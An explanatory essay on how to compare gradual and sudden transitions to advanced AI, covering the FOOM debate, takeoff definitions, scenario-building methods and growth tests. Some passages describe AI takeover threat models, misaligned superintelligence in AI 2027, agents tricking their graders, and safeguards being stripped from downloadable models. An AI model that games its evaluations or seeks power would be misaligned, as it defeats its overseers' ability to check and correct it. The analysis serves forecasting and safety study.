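# Gradual and sudden transitions to advanced AI: how to compare the scenarios

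## What is being compared, and why there is no precedent

The transition to advanced AI is the period between AI having limited effects and AI doing most cognitive work. Researchers describe very different ways it could go. In some accounts it takes decades, in others a single AI system goes from unremarkable to dominant within weeks, and in others governments or companies deliberately slow the process. Comparing these accounts means asking how gradual each transition is, whether human values and institutions survive it, and how likely it is. There is no past case to check the answers against.

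### The terms

*Advanced AI* is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. It includes *superintelligence*, which greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. Much of the literature instead uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which different writers define differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies it to systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The expert surveys it reviews use a harder test, which is that machines outperform people at every task. Some of the disagreement over dates comes only from this difference in definition.

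In AI research, *takeoff* means the rise in AI capability, or in its effects, around and after human level. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes it as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. Capability and effects can grow at different rates, since AI systems may improve in months while courts, hospitals and factories take years to change how they work.

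An *intelligence explosion* is a sharp acceleration of AI progress that happens because AI does the research that improves AI. The process behind it is *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system improves its own methods of thinking, then uses the better methods to find the next improvement. This process does not guarantee an explosion, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the system may gain less from each round.

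A *scenario* is an internally consistent account of how the transition could go. A *forecast* attaches a probability or a date to an event, so later events can support it or count against it. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments likewise use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios. (Language models did the primary drafting of their report, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.) Readers can easily mistake a scenario for a forecast. Each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable, because all the details have to come true together.

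### How the dispute arose

The dispute has its roots in an argument that the statistician Irving John Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building this machine early. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He did not say how fast the explosion would happen, and the premise that each machine can design a better one does not determine whether the next takes a week or thirty years.

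The debate turned to the speed of the transition in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Both men expected major changes this century. According to Haggstrom (2013), Hanson expected people to learn to run copies of human brains as software, which would quickly and vastly change work and the economy. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that an AI would build a smarter AI, and so on, until within weeks or even hours one could take over the world.

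Yudkowsky called this "FOOM" and described it as a fast, local increase in capability, in which one system leaves everyone else behind within weeks or hours. He later allowed that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. He reasoned that an AI that rewrites its own algorithms can change the process that improves it, whereas in earlier cases that process stayed fixed. Natural selection has worked on genes for billions of years, but genes have hardly ever changed how natural selection works. People invented writing and science, yet they think with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. If programmers ask a self-rewriting AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories, and its own memory runs on the old method, it can install the new one and think better when it works on the next problem.

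He compared the threshold with nuclear fission, where a tiny, smooth change in the cause can produce an abrupt change in the result. If each neutron releases 0.9994 further neutrons on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.0006 it keeps growing. After ten thousand generations, the lower rate leaves about a quarter of one per cent of the original number of neutrons, while the higher rate multiplies that number by about 400.

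Hanson objected mostly to the word "local". He asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools in private until it can suddenly dominate most industries, and asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance. His real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and he expected the same of minds.

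He also estimated that, on Yudkowsky's view as he understood it, an AI would have to grow in capability by more than twenty orders of magnitude, some sixty doublings, in roughly a week to go from unimportant to able to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that he instead expected some number of years of work up to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth before the AI had nanotechnology, and more after that. Much of the disagreement was about what intelligence consists of. If a few deep insights into architecture account for most of it, one team can find them and get far ahead of the others, but a lone team has little chance if most of it is accumulated content. Nobody in 2008 could settle this, and both men argued largely from analogy.

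They also disagreed about what could be lost. Hanson saw humanity's inheritance as a growing stock of innovations, from living cells to industrial economies, and expected beliefs and values to keep changing as it grew. He described emulated people who are only mildly upset at dying because recent copies of them live on, and said this did not seem terrible to him. To readers who feared that one competitor would dominate the rest, he suggested encouraging information leaks and shared standards, which let others copy the leader. Yudkowsky expected the values of the first self-improving AI to become permanently fixed. He thought they would be wrong by default, because researchers with shallow insight would have built it. He asked Hanson what good a future could contain if almost nobody in it valued that good.

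Hanson and Yudkowsky met again before an audience in 2011 to debate whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers and industrialists did of theirs. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson reported that the audience voted 45 to 40 against him before the debate and 33 to 32 for him afterwards, but he thought the result probably meant little.

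The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question a vocabulary and a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts lists his three speeds: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The formula, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* restates it, is

growth in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Once the system contributes to its own improvement, optimization power rises with intelligence. If it rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear, and if recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. Bostrom thought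 a fall likely and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more probable than a slow one, though he did not rule out a slow one. A fast takeoff mattered to him because people would have no time to react, so any safeguards would have to be in place beforehand. The guide's host did not think the argument held. The formula is true by definition, so the conclusion depends on how recalcitrance behaves, which the definition does not determine.

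Meanwhile, machine learning had advanced far faster than brain emulation, and Hanson's version of the gradualist case had begun to look dated. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes how the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) compared a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across the economy, and thought the second more likely. His argument, which does not depend on brain emulation, was that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system will already transform economic growth and military power. He considered the strongest counterargument to be the transition from chimpanzees to humans, in which a small biological change had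 enormous consequences. He answered that natural selection did not select for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers will work directly on making their systems useful. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Christiano thought the disagreement affected what kind of world people should prepare for. If he was right, weaker AI systems would already have transformed the world by the time the most powerful ones arrived, whereas the other side's view implied that the decisive system would arrive in a world much like that of 2018. His "slow takeoff" would therefore change more things, sooner, than a fast one would. Alexander explains in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* that the researcher Tom Davidson considers the label a misnomer for this reason, since progress can be gradual and continuous and still frighteningly fast.

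### Three criteria of different kinds

In these exchanges speed, value and probability often arrive in the same sentence, and an analyst has to pull them apart.

Gradualness describes how change is spread over time, and two people with opposite values can agree about it. Preservation is an evaluation of how well human values, human control and working institutions survive the transition, so it depends partly on what the evaluator cares about. Hanson, for example, is calm about changing values, while Yudkowsky is alarmed. There are reasons to expect a connection between gradualness and preservation. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an explosion would force decisions about issues such as the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space, and would leave far less time for them than human institutions normally take. This hypothesis about how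 speed affects preservation needs testing, since a slow transition can also end badly.

The likelihood of a scenario is the confidence in it that the evidence warrants. New evidence can change the likelihood overnight, even if the description of the scenario stays the same.

So a total score makes no sense. If one invented scenario scores 0.9 out of 1 for preservation and 0.1 for likelihood, and another scores 0.1 and 0.9, both total 1.0, even though the first is a good future that probably won't happen and the second is a ruinous one that probably will. Adding the marks raises the ruinous future's score because it is likely. Someone choosing between policies can properly multiply the value of each outcome by its probability under each policy and compare the sums, but this ranks policies rather than scenarios. Gradualness counts in that calculation only through its effects on what survives,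 unless the analyst values slow change for its own sake.

### What "no precedent" means

No earlier technology did the research that improved it. Tools have always helped people make better tools, and Hanson accepted that up to three bursts of mutual improvement had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy, but human brains supplied the ideas in all of them. An AI that took over this work would be new, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on that. History may still be useful, but without an exact precedent people have to choose among inexact ones, and their choice largely determines their answer. Hanson thought the right comparison was the arrival of humans, farming and industry, while Yudkowsky preferred the origin of life and the origin of human minds.

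Forecasts of this transition also have no track record. A weather service that announces a 70 per cent chance of rain on a thousand days can check whether rain fell on about seven hundred of them. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts, which such a check requires, among the field's main weaknesses. Some predictions set dates that have now passed. Good, for example, thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His error about the date does not show whether the transition, once begun, will take days or decades. The 2008 debate is also mostly undecided. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score it, one commenter was willing to decide a few questions in favour of one man or the other but would postpone judgement on most of the rest.

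In late 2026 people still do most cognitive work, though AI systems have begun to do part of the research that improves AI. Sam Altman, who has a commercial interest in the subject as chief executive of OpenAI, said in July that the singularity (an older word for a runaway transition) had arrived, while describing it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Both sides of the old dispute over whether the transition will be gradual or sudden could cite his statement as support.

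The order of work matters because there is so little to check the results against. An analyst first describes the scenarios in common terms, measures how gradual each one is, and judges what each would preserve. The analyst then estimates how likely each scenario is, ranks them, and revises the analysis whenever new evidence arrives. Someone who starts with the probabilities will tend to drop the unlikely disasters before finding out how bad they are.

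## Describing the scenarios so that they can be compared

Two of the best-known accounts of the transition are mostly about different things. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows one company's research programme from its first useful agents to superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is about how long societies take to absorb an invention. To judge which one describes the more gradual transition, we first need to find a variable that both cover.

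People who build scenarios usually work in one of three ways. Some write a dated narrative, some place several futures on two axes, and some list the dimensions along which futures can differ and then work through the combinations. Foresight researchers call the third method morphological analysis.

### Dated narratives

A dated narrative starts from the present and describes, period by period, what the main actors would do next. *AI 2027* is one example, written by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group drew on trend extrapolation, war games and comments from experts, and offered the story as its best guess about the future.

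In *AI 2027*, the acceleration starts with a "superhuman coder", which co-author Eli Lifland described on the Lawfare podcast as an AI system as good as the best human programmer, only much faster and cheaper. By the middle of 2027, the models Agent-2 and Agent-3 do most of the research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and algorithmic progress there is ten times faster than before. The company then builds Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. Misaligned superintelligence, whose goals differ from those its developers intended, follows by the end of the year, while the United States and China race each other. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and one with a slowdown. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, summed up the outcome in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) as oligarchy or extinction.

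Writing a narrative forces the author to settle questions that a phrase like "AI automates research" leaves open, such as who holds the chips and what a government does once it finds out. When the AI Futures Project announced its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), it said the point was to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions like doom or utopia. But a single narrative contains only the choices its author thought of. One reader of the announcement admired the detail but objected that the scenario never considers the US government taking over the AI companies, even though the companies' unpopularity could make this a winning policy.

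Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an argument rather than a narrative, so an analyst has to extract the scenario from it. They divide the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in the legal journal Jotwell uses law firms to illustrate the stages. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many firms adopt the tool. Each stage has its own timescale, so diffusion can be slow even when inventions come quickly. On the slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan wrote that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

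*AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be small. It considers the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, whereas *AI 2027* takes it for granted. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that a technology's effects on society emerge from how people and the technology interact, and tend not to be predictable from the technology alone. If this is right, a narrative that derives social change from a series of model releases can illustrate a possibility but has little claim to be a forecast.

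### Two axes

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five scenarios in July 2025. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents them on a chart with the speed of AI progress on the vertical axis and the concentration of advanced AI development on the horizontal axis.

- In Plateau, developers run out of good data, agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose interest.
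- In Big AI, capable agents still need human supervision, and a handful of American firms dominate.
- In Diplomacy, a major AI incident slows the growth of training.
- In Arms Race, the United States and China back rival national efforts.
- In Take-off, AI systems that improve themselves reach superintelligence.

A chart like this fits on one page, and a minister can remember it. Özcan and colleagues concede that the axes are "not precisely defined" and that the position of each scenario is approximate. The centre did estimate two quantities for each year of each scenario: the computation used in the largest training run and the score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The computation at first grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. On RE-Bench, the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. From a 2024 baseline of 0.75, scores rise by roughly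 0.05 to 0.1 at a time in the gradual scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the faster ones. These figures make "speed" more definite, but the team derived them from the storylines, so readers cannot use them to check the storylines.

Two axes also leave a lot out, because a scenario's position on them does not determine how much the transition preserves. Every scenario in the set has two endings, and in Plateau they diverge after one company, FrontierAI, gambles on a final enormous training run. If the run disappoints, AI stocks crash, people have time to adapt, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary and widely available tool. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download. By December 2027 a research collective has broken the model's safeguards, and hackers go on to use uncensored versions against retailers, logistics networks and city governments. Plateau has a single position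 on the chart, but its two endings leave institutions in very different condition.

### Morphological analysis

The centre used the chart only to present the scenarios. It built them using morphological analysis, and its account of the method is detailed enough to follow step by step.

The team first collected 25 parameters that could change a major policy decision. It cut them to nine by setting aside those that mostly cause the others or mostly result from them, and defined each of the nine so that it is either true or false. For example, "automated AI R&D" is true if AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold, whether or not anyone deploys them for it. "Clear front-runner" is true if one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.

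Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, too many for anyone to think through one at a time. The Centre for Future Generations therefore looked at pairs and triplets of parameters. Striking out one pair of answers removes a quarter of the whole set, or 128 combinations. The team gives four examples of what it struck out:

- an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, since governments would probably not make AI a national security priority without the gains such research brings;
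- unsolved alignment without automated AI research, because weaker systems make misalignment less pressing;
- a clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead over China, unless an international agreement coordinates development;
- powerful downloadable models that nobody misuses on a large scale.

These four rules alone would reduce the 512 combinations to 210. The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, which it revised further in response to experts' comments before publication.

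The method's main advantage is turning up combinations nobody has written a story about, and anyone who disagrees with a deletion can reverse it. The deletions are judgements made on different grounds. The team calls an arms race without automated research unrealistic, but it dropped the scenario of well-behaved downloadable models "not because it is unlikely" but because policymakers have more to learn from cases of misuse. The remaining scenarios therefore contain more trouble than an even-handed sample would, so the share that end badly does not indicate how likely a bad outcome is. The centre considered assigning likelihoods and decided against it. The UK's Government Office for Science, which the centre says used the same method, likewise describes the scenarios in its *AI Scenarios 2030* as tools for testing policy, not predictions.

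The choice of dimensions also depends on what the scenarios are for. The team left "discontinuous take-off", in which a leading developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month, out of its final nine parameters because it thought such a jump mattered mostly by making misalignment more likely. This is defensible in a set for policymakers, but an analyst who wants to compare scenarios by how gradual they are needs to include that parameter.

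Kyle Kilian, Christopher Ventura and Mark Bailey used a longer list in *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence and the question of control* (2023), a study that also surveyed experts. Their *Definitions for Conditions* lists 15 dimensions, each with three or four values. Some concern the technology, such as its capability, the speed of takeoff, and whether current methods are enough. Others concern who develops it and where, how companies and governments compete, how strong governance is, and which kind of risk is greatest. Governance, for instance, can be weak, moderate or strong, where strong means international agreements with inspections like those for nuclear material.

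Choosing one value from each dimension gives about 34 million combinations, so analysts check pairs instead. There are only 1,074 pairs of values from different dimensions, and a small team could go through them in a few days.

The procedure works only if the dimensions are separate and the values within each do not overlap, and this list meets neither condition. Takeoff speed has a slow value, measured in decades, and two moderate values, which range from many months to less than a decade. Sudden takeoff appears instead under capability, as part of the definition of human-level general AI. An analyst therefore cannot enter a scenario in which AI of that generality arrives slowly without contradicting the definition. Two of the time frames also overlap. One covers arrival before 2040 and the next covers 2035 to 2070, so two experts who both expect arrival in 2037 could choose different time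 frames.

### Sorting by cause

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), distinguishes four routes from human-level AI to artificial superintelligence (ASI) by what drives them. It characterises ASI as more capable than large organisations of people.

| Route | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|
| More computing power, larger models and more data | How far increases in scale turn into new abilities |
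| New methods that replace the current ones | When they will come and what obstacles they will bring |
| Many AI agents that work together | How intelligence emerges in large groups of agents |
| AI that improves AI | Whether progress explodes, fades quickly or does something in between |

Genewein and colleagues say that the four routes can run in parallel and that progress on one may speed up the others. A company might use AI researchers to find a new method and then use that method to train a model at a larger scale, which would combine three routes. It is therefore better to describe each scenario by how much each route contributes than to treat the routes as rival scenarios and divide 100 per cent of probability among them. In *AI 2027*, for example, nearly all the acceleration comes from AI that improves AI.

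Genewein and colleagues also describe a future that needs none of the four routes, in which the best AI systems stop improving but better chips and more efficient software keep cutting the cost of running them fourfold each year. A workload that needs a billion dollars of computing today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years, because 4⁶ is 4,096. Work that only the richest laboratories can now afford would become cheap, which they call cognitive industrialisation. They admit that the fall in cost could be smaller if most useful work turns out to need larger models. Even so, AI's effects on the economy could keep growing for years after its abilities had levelled off, and a description with a single entry for "speed" would leave this out.

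### One label, several variables

The most common fault in descriptions of the transition is using one label for several variables. Bostrom and Christiano, for instance, both wrote of a "slow takeoff" but meant transitions of very different speeds, so two people who agree that takeoff will be slow can still expect worlds with little in common.

The word "normal" causes similar trouble. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from gradual impacts that AI is continuous with past technologies, and from that continuity that it is normal. The critique accepts that the impacts may come gradually at first but denies that the rest follows. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum asked in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* whether Narayanan and Kapoor expect steady progress, over a few decades, to systems that can replace people in much of their work. If they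 do, "normal" describes the pace of the transition but hardly describes its outcome.

The scenarios are easier to compare in a table that gives each variable its own column. A wiki page, *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, does this for five well-known positions, including that of the engineer Eric Drexler, who expects many specialised AI services instead of one general agent. The question marks show where the wiki's compiler was unsure.

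| Position | Major change in the world before the critical threshold | Intelligence explosion | Discontinuity | One project can get far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hanson | Yes | No? | No | No |
| Drexler | Yes | No? | No | No? |

The second column of answers is surprising because Christiano, the best-known defender of slow takeoff, considers an intelligence explosion very likely. Evidence for an explosion therefore does not count against his view. He and Yudkowsky disagree about what happens before the explosion and whether one project gets far ahead of the others. There is similar doubt about Hanson because he objected to a local explosion, not to fast growth in general.

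The compiler notes that Kokotajlo has several scenarios in mind and that one row of the table cannot represent them all. The compiler also finds it odd for a project to dominate without a discontinuity, since a dominant project could probably produce a discontinuity soon afterwards.

Some of that oddity comes from the column heading. The wiki defines a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else in the world combined, which mixes a jump in the technology with who owns it. If researchers published a greatly improved algorithm, every laboratory could make the same jump in the same month and none would dominate. A company with a steady six-month lead might also become dominant without any jump, because progress had become so fast that six months meant a large gap in capability. It is clearer to use "discontinuity" only for a single step equal to many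 years of progress at the earlier rate, and to record separately who benefits from it.

### Five running cases

Five cases cover most of the disagreement, and the rest of the comparison uses them as examples. Not every author answered these questions directly, so some entries below are interpretations of the storylines.

| Case | Change before the most powerful AI arrives | Intelligence explosion | Discontinuity | One dominant project |
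|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research automated within months (*AI 2027*) | Some, over a year or two | Yes | No single step required | One company leads a race |
| Continuous but fast growth (Christiano, Davidson) | Large | Yes | No | No |
| Slow diffusion (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Spread over decades | No | No | No |
| Brain emulation first (Hanson) | Large | Doubtful | No | No |
| Deliberately slowed transition (Plan A) | Very large | Yes, around 2040 | None planned | No, the United States and China keep level |

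The second and fourth cases look nearly identical in this table, and the wiki's compiler was also unsure how Hanson's view differs from Christiano's. The cases differ in where the new minds come from. Emulated brains count as advanced AI, but they begin with the memories and attachments of particular people. This greatly affects what survives a transition, so the emulation case stays on the list even though emulation is progressing slowly.

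The slow-diffusion case depends least on what happens inside AI companies. In this scenario, change could take decades even if AI systems improve rapidly on tests of ability, because organisations are slow to adopt them. Evidence about AI research therefore bears much more directly on the first case than on this one.

Plan A is part of *AI 2040*, a scenario by six authors, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, with a starting point similar to that of *AI 2027*. Without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Instead, the two governments agree to find the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that each side can audit. *AI 2040* estimates that they could trace 98.5 per cent of the chips. From the early 2030s, the governments raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s, they pause at systems about as capable as the most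 gifted people and set those systems to work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are fully aligned, they hand over a few ultimate powers, such as control of nuclear weapons, and an intelligence explosion soon follows.

Measured by capability, Plan A is the most cautious of the three cases that include a definite intelligence explosion, but it may be one of the fastest on the list in its effect on ordinary life in the 2030s. In Alexander's account, the economy grows at double-digit and even triple-digit rates, and a yearly payment to each citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

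Plan A also differs from *AI 2027* in purpose. *AI 2027* was a best guess about what people would do, whereas Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A is a recommendation and not a prediction. Alexander explains that Plan A assumes the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave believably and try to thwart it when that suits them. If Plan A preserves more, some of the difference comes from the slower pace and some from the assumption of wise leaders. An analyst has to separate the two before crediting the pace.

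Several well-developed futures fall outside the five cases. The Foresight Institute wrote two scenarios to widen a discussion that it thought dwelt on a few familiar trajectories. In one, people rely on powerful AI tools with limited ability to act on their own, and in the other, decentralised groups speed up defensive technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further than Plan A. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous advances while people keep the AI applications they already have. *AI 2040* also briefly sketches an indefinite halt, which Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* lists as Plan S. While such a halt holds, or while progress stays stuck as in the centre's Plateau, there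 may be no transition to measure as gradual or sudden. These futures still take some of the probability that would otherwise go to the five cases, and governments can still aim for them.

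## Measuring how gradual a scenario is

The word "gradual" covers two properties, speed and continuity. Speed is how long a transition takes between two chosen points. Continuity is whether progress follows the path that earlier progress would lead people to expect. A transition can be continuous but fast. For example, an index of AI ability might climb one point a day for a hundred days, by the end of which AI does most cognitive work. The climb has no jumps, but it ends before most legislatures could respond. A transition can also be slow but contain a discontinuity, as it would if the index rose slowly for thirty years, jumped thirty points overnight, then rose slowly for another thirty years.

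*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists more than ten meanings of "takeoff", many of which are too loose to apply to a scenario. Five measures give a number or a clear yes or no, but they can rank the same two scenarios in opposite orders.

### Time between two levels of ability

Bostrom measured takeoff as the time from roughly human-level machine intelligence to strong superintelligence, which he defined as a level far beyond the combined intelligence of everyone alive. *Superintelligence 6* describes two points in between. The first is "crossover", when the system's own work begins to drive most of its further improvement. The second is when a single system matches the whole of human civilisation. An analyst who measures only up to this second point will get a shorter takeoff than Bostrom for the same scenario.

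Deciding when to start measuring is harder. Computers have long been far better than people at arithmetic and recall, and they may remain worse at other things for years. One participant in the reading group argued that an AI whose quality of thought reached human level would immediately be superintelligent, because it would also have its other advantages. By Bostrom's measure, that takeoff would take no time, even if the progress leading up to it took twenty years. AI Impacts notes more generally that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are ambiguous.

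People can also do very different amounts of work in the same amount of time. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring takeoff by how much useful alignment work people can do before superintelligence arrives, and imagines that better tools make every computer scientist a hundred times as effective. They could then do nearly six years of today's research in three weeks. But nobody knows how to forecast such a multiplier, and it would not apply everywhere. For example, a court that needs eighteen months to hear an appeal may still need that long.

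*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, by Tom Davidson, replaces the single point called "human level" with a range. It measures the time from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily do all of them, weighting the tasks by their economic value in 2022. Davidson put the probability that this would take less than three years at 50 per cent, or about 30 per cent when he counted only the tasks involved in AI research. His beliefs about the technology were the same for both estimates. The estimates differ because he expected AI to take over AI research earlier than the rest of the economy, so research would already be moving fast when the economy-wide period began.

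Davidson points out a weakness in measuring from the point when AI could do 20 per cent of today's cognitive tasks. Machines may have taken over more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, but the methods involved brought nobody close to automating the rest. If AI reached 20 per cent by similarly narrow means, the measured transition could last decades while life felt normal. An analyst also has to judge what AI *could* do, which is harder to observe than what it does. The measured period ends before superintelligence, and Davidson separately estimated that the remaining step would take less than a year.

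### Growth in world output

Christiano's test uses world output, so it doesn't require judging when AI has reached human level. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise it is fast. The four years must end before the one-year doubling begins, because a four-year interval that included that year would also show a doubling, and takeoff in any growing economy would count as slow.

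Two invented growth paths show how the test works.

| | Growth in successive years | Growth in output over the four years before the last | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 3, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100% | 1.10 × 1.20 × 1.30 × 1.50 ≈ 2.6 times | Slow |
| Path B | 3, 3, 4, 6 and 100% | 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.04 × 1.06 ≈ 1.17 times | Fast |

Both paths end with a year in which output doubles. By then, people on path A have already lived through several extraordinary years. On path B, output has grown only 17 per cent in the previous four years, and the statistics have given little warning.

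The threshold is average growth of 18.9 per cent a year. Four years at 19 per cent pass the test and four years at 18 per cent fail it, though people living through them would hardly notice the difference. Christiano adds that a slow takeoff should contain an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. Path A would narrowly meet this condition too if it followed three years of 3 per cent growth, since output would multiply by 2.03 over the eight years.

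A path can pass the test for a slow takeoff and still feel abrupt. A calculation in the discussion of *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and that its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from the same level as human output to three times that level. Over the previous four years, total output rises 1.98-fold, just short of the doubling needed to pass. If human output also grows by 2 per cent a year, total output rises about 2.1-fold over those four years and the takeoff counts as slow, even though annual growth goes from under 5 per cent to about 100 per cent in five years.

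The test gives no result if output never doubles in a single year. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls this "no takeoff" and treats it as a third possibility. World output can also be a poor measure of what AI is doing. If AI makes half the goods in the economy very cheap and leaves the rest as they are, measured output is almost the same whether prices for the first half fall tenfold or ten-thousandfold. And on Yudkowsky's view, growth could stay near 5 per cent a year until AI kills everyone.

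### Why "slow takeoff" misleads

The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* agrees with Davidson that "slow takeoff" is a misnomer. It says the term has caused a lot of wasted argument and predicts that policymakers will wrongly take it to mean that advanced AI is far away. Its author weakly expects a smooth takeoff to reach a given level of capability earlier than a sharp one would. If AI becomes useful in stages, it can speed up research at every stage, whereas in a sharp takeoff it contributes little until near the end.

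In the discussion, one commenter recalled describing Christiano's version as the industrial revolution a hundred times faster, which would fit 150 years into eighteen months. Another thought Christiano had five to ten years in mind. Either would be slow only compared with a takeoff that lasts days.

When a takeoff begins is a separate question from how long it lasts. One commenter supposed that training the first AI to transform the world takes 3 × 10³³ computing operations and training a superintelligence takes 10³⁴, about three times as many. Developers might need many years to afford the first training run and only one more year to afford the second. A forecaster who expected this would predict long timelines and a short, smooth takeoff.

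The replies proposed many substitute labels, including smooth and sharp, soft and hard, and tortoise and hare. A description such as "a takeoff of months, from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks" is more informative than any of these pairs because it names the two end points and the unit.

### Jumps above the trend

The researchers at AI Impacts measured continuity by asking how many years of earlier progress a single advance is worth. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation, which in symbols is

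size of the discontinuity = (new value − last value) / earlier progress per year − years since the last value

In its example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. At that rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Dividing the excess over the trend by the yearly rate gives the same result. Suppose an AI index rises 15 points a year and last stood at 150. A year later, a new model scores 195, when the score expected from the trend was 165. The excess is 30 points, and dividing it by 15 gives a discontinuity of two years. AI Impacts reports only discontinuities worth at least ten years of progress, and calls those worth at least a hundred years large. A two-year jump in AI would not appear on its list, though it might upset a government's plans for the next two years.

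The earlier rate depends on how someone draws the trend. AI Impacts usually chooses a straight line or an exponential curve, leaning towards the exponential in doubtful cases. If progress seems to have settled into a faster mode, the researchers start a new trend at the third point. These choices are matters of judgement, and they can decide the result. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, with a linear or exponential trend, one measure of Royal Navy battleship size has eleven jumps equal to ten to a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and another has six. With a hyperbolic trend, whose growth rate keeps rising, neither measure has jumps of that size.

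Long-run economic history raises the same difficulty. If Hanson is right that growth has come in a series of ever faster modes, someone extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have counted much of the nineteenth as a break in the trend, though a longer record might have led them to expect it.

A starting value of zero can also distort the calculation. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a brand of scooter whose total number went from zero to one on the first day of production. Because the earlier rate of progress was zero, that step counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts excludes such cases from its estimate of how often technologies make sudden jumps. It also excludes any point with fewer than two earlier readings, because there is no trend to compare it with.

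### The leader's distance from the rest

A takeoff can be spread evenly across the world or confined to one project. Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky was about this unevenness, which needs a separate measure. An analyst can count the months until the next project reaches the leader's present level, or compare the two projects' abilities on a common scale.

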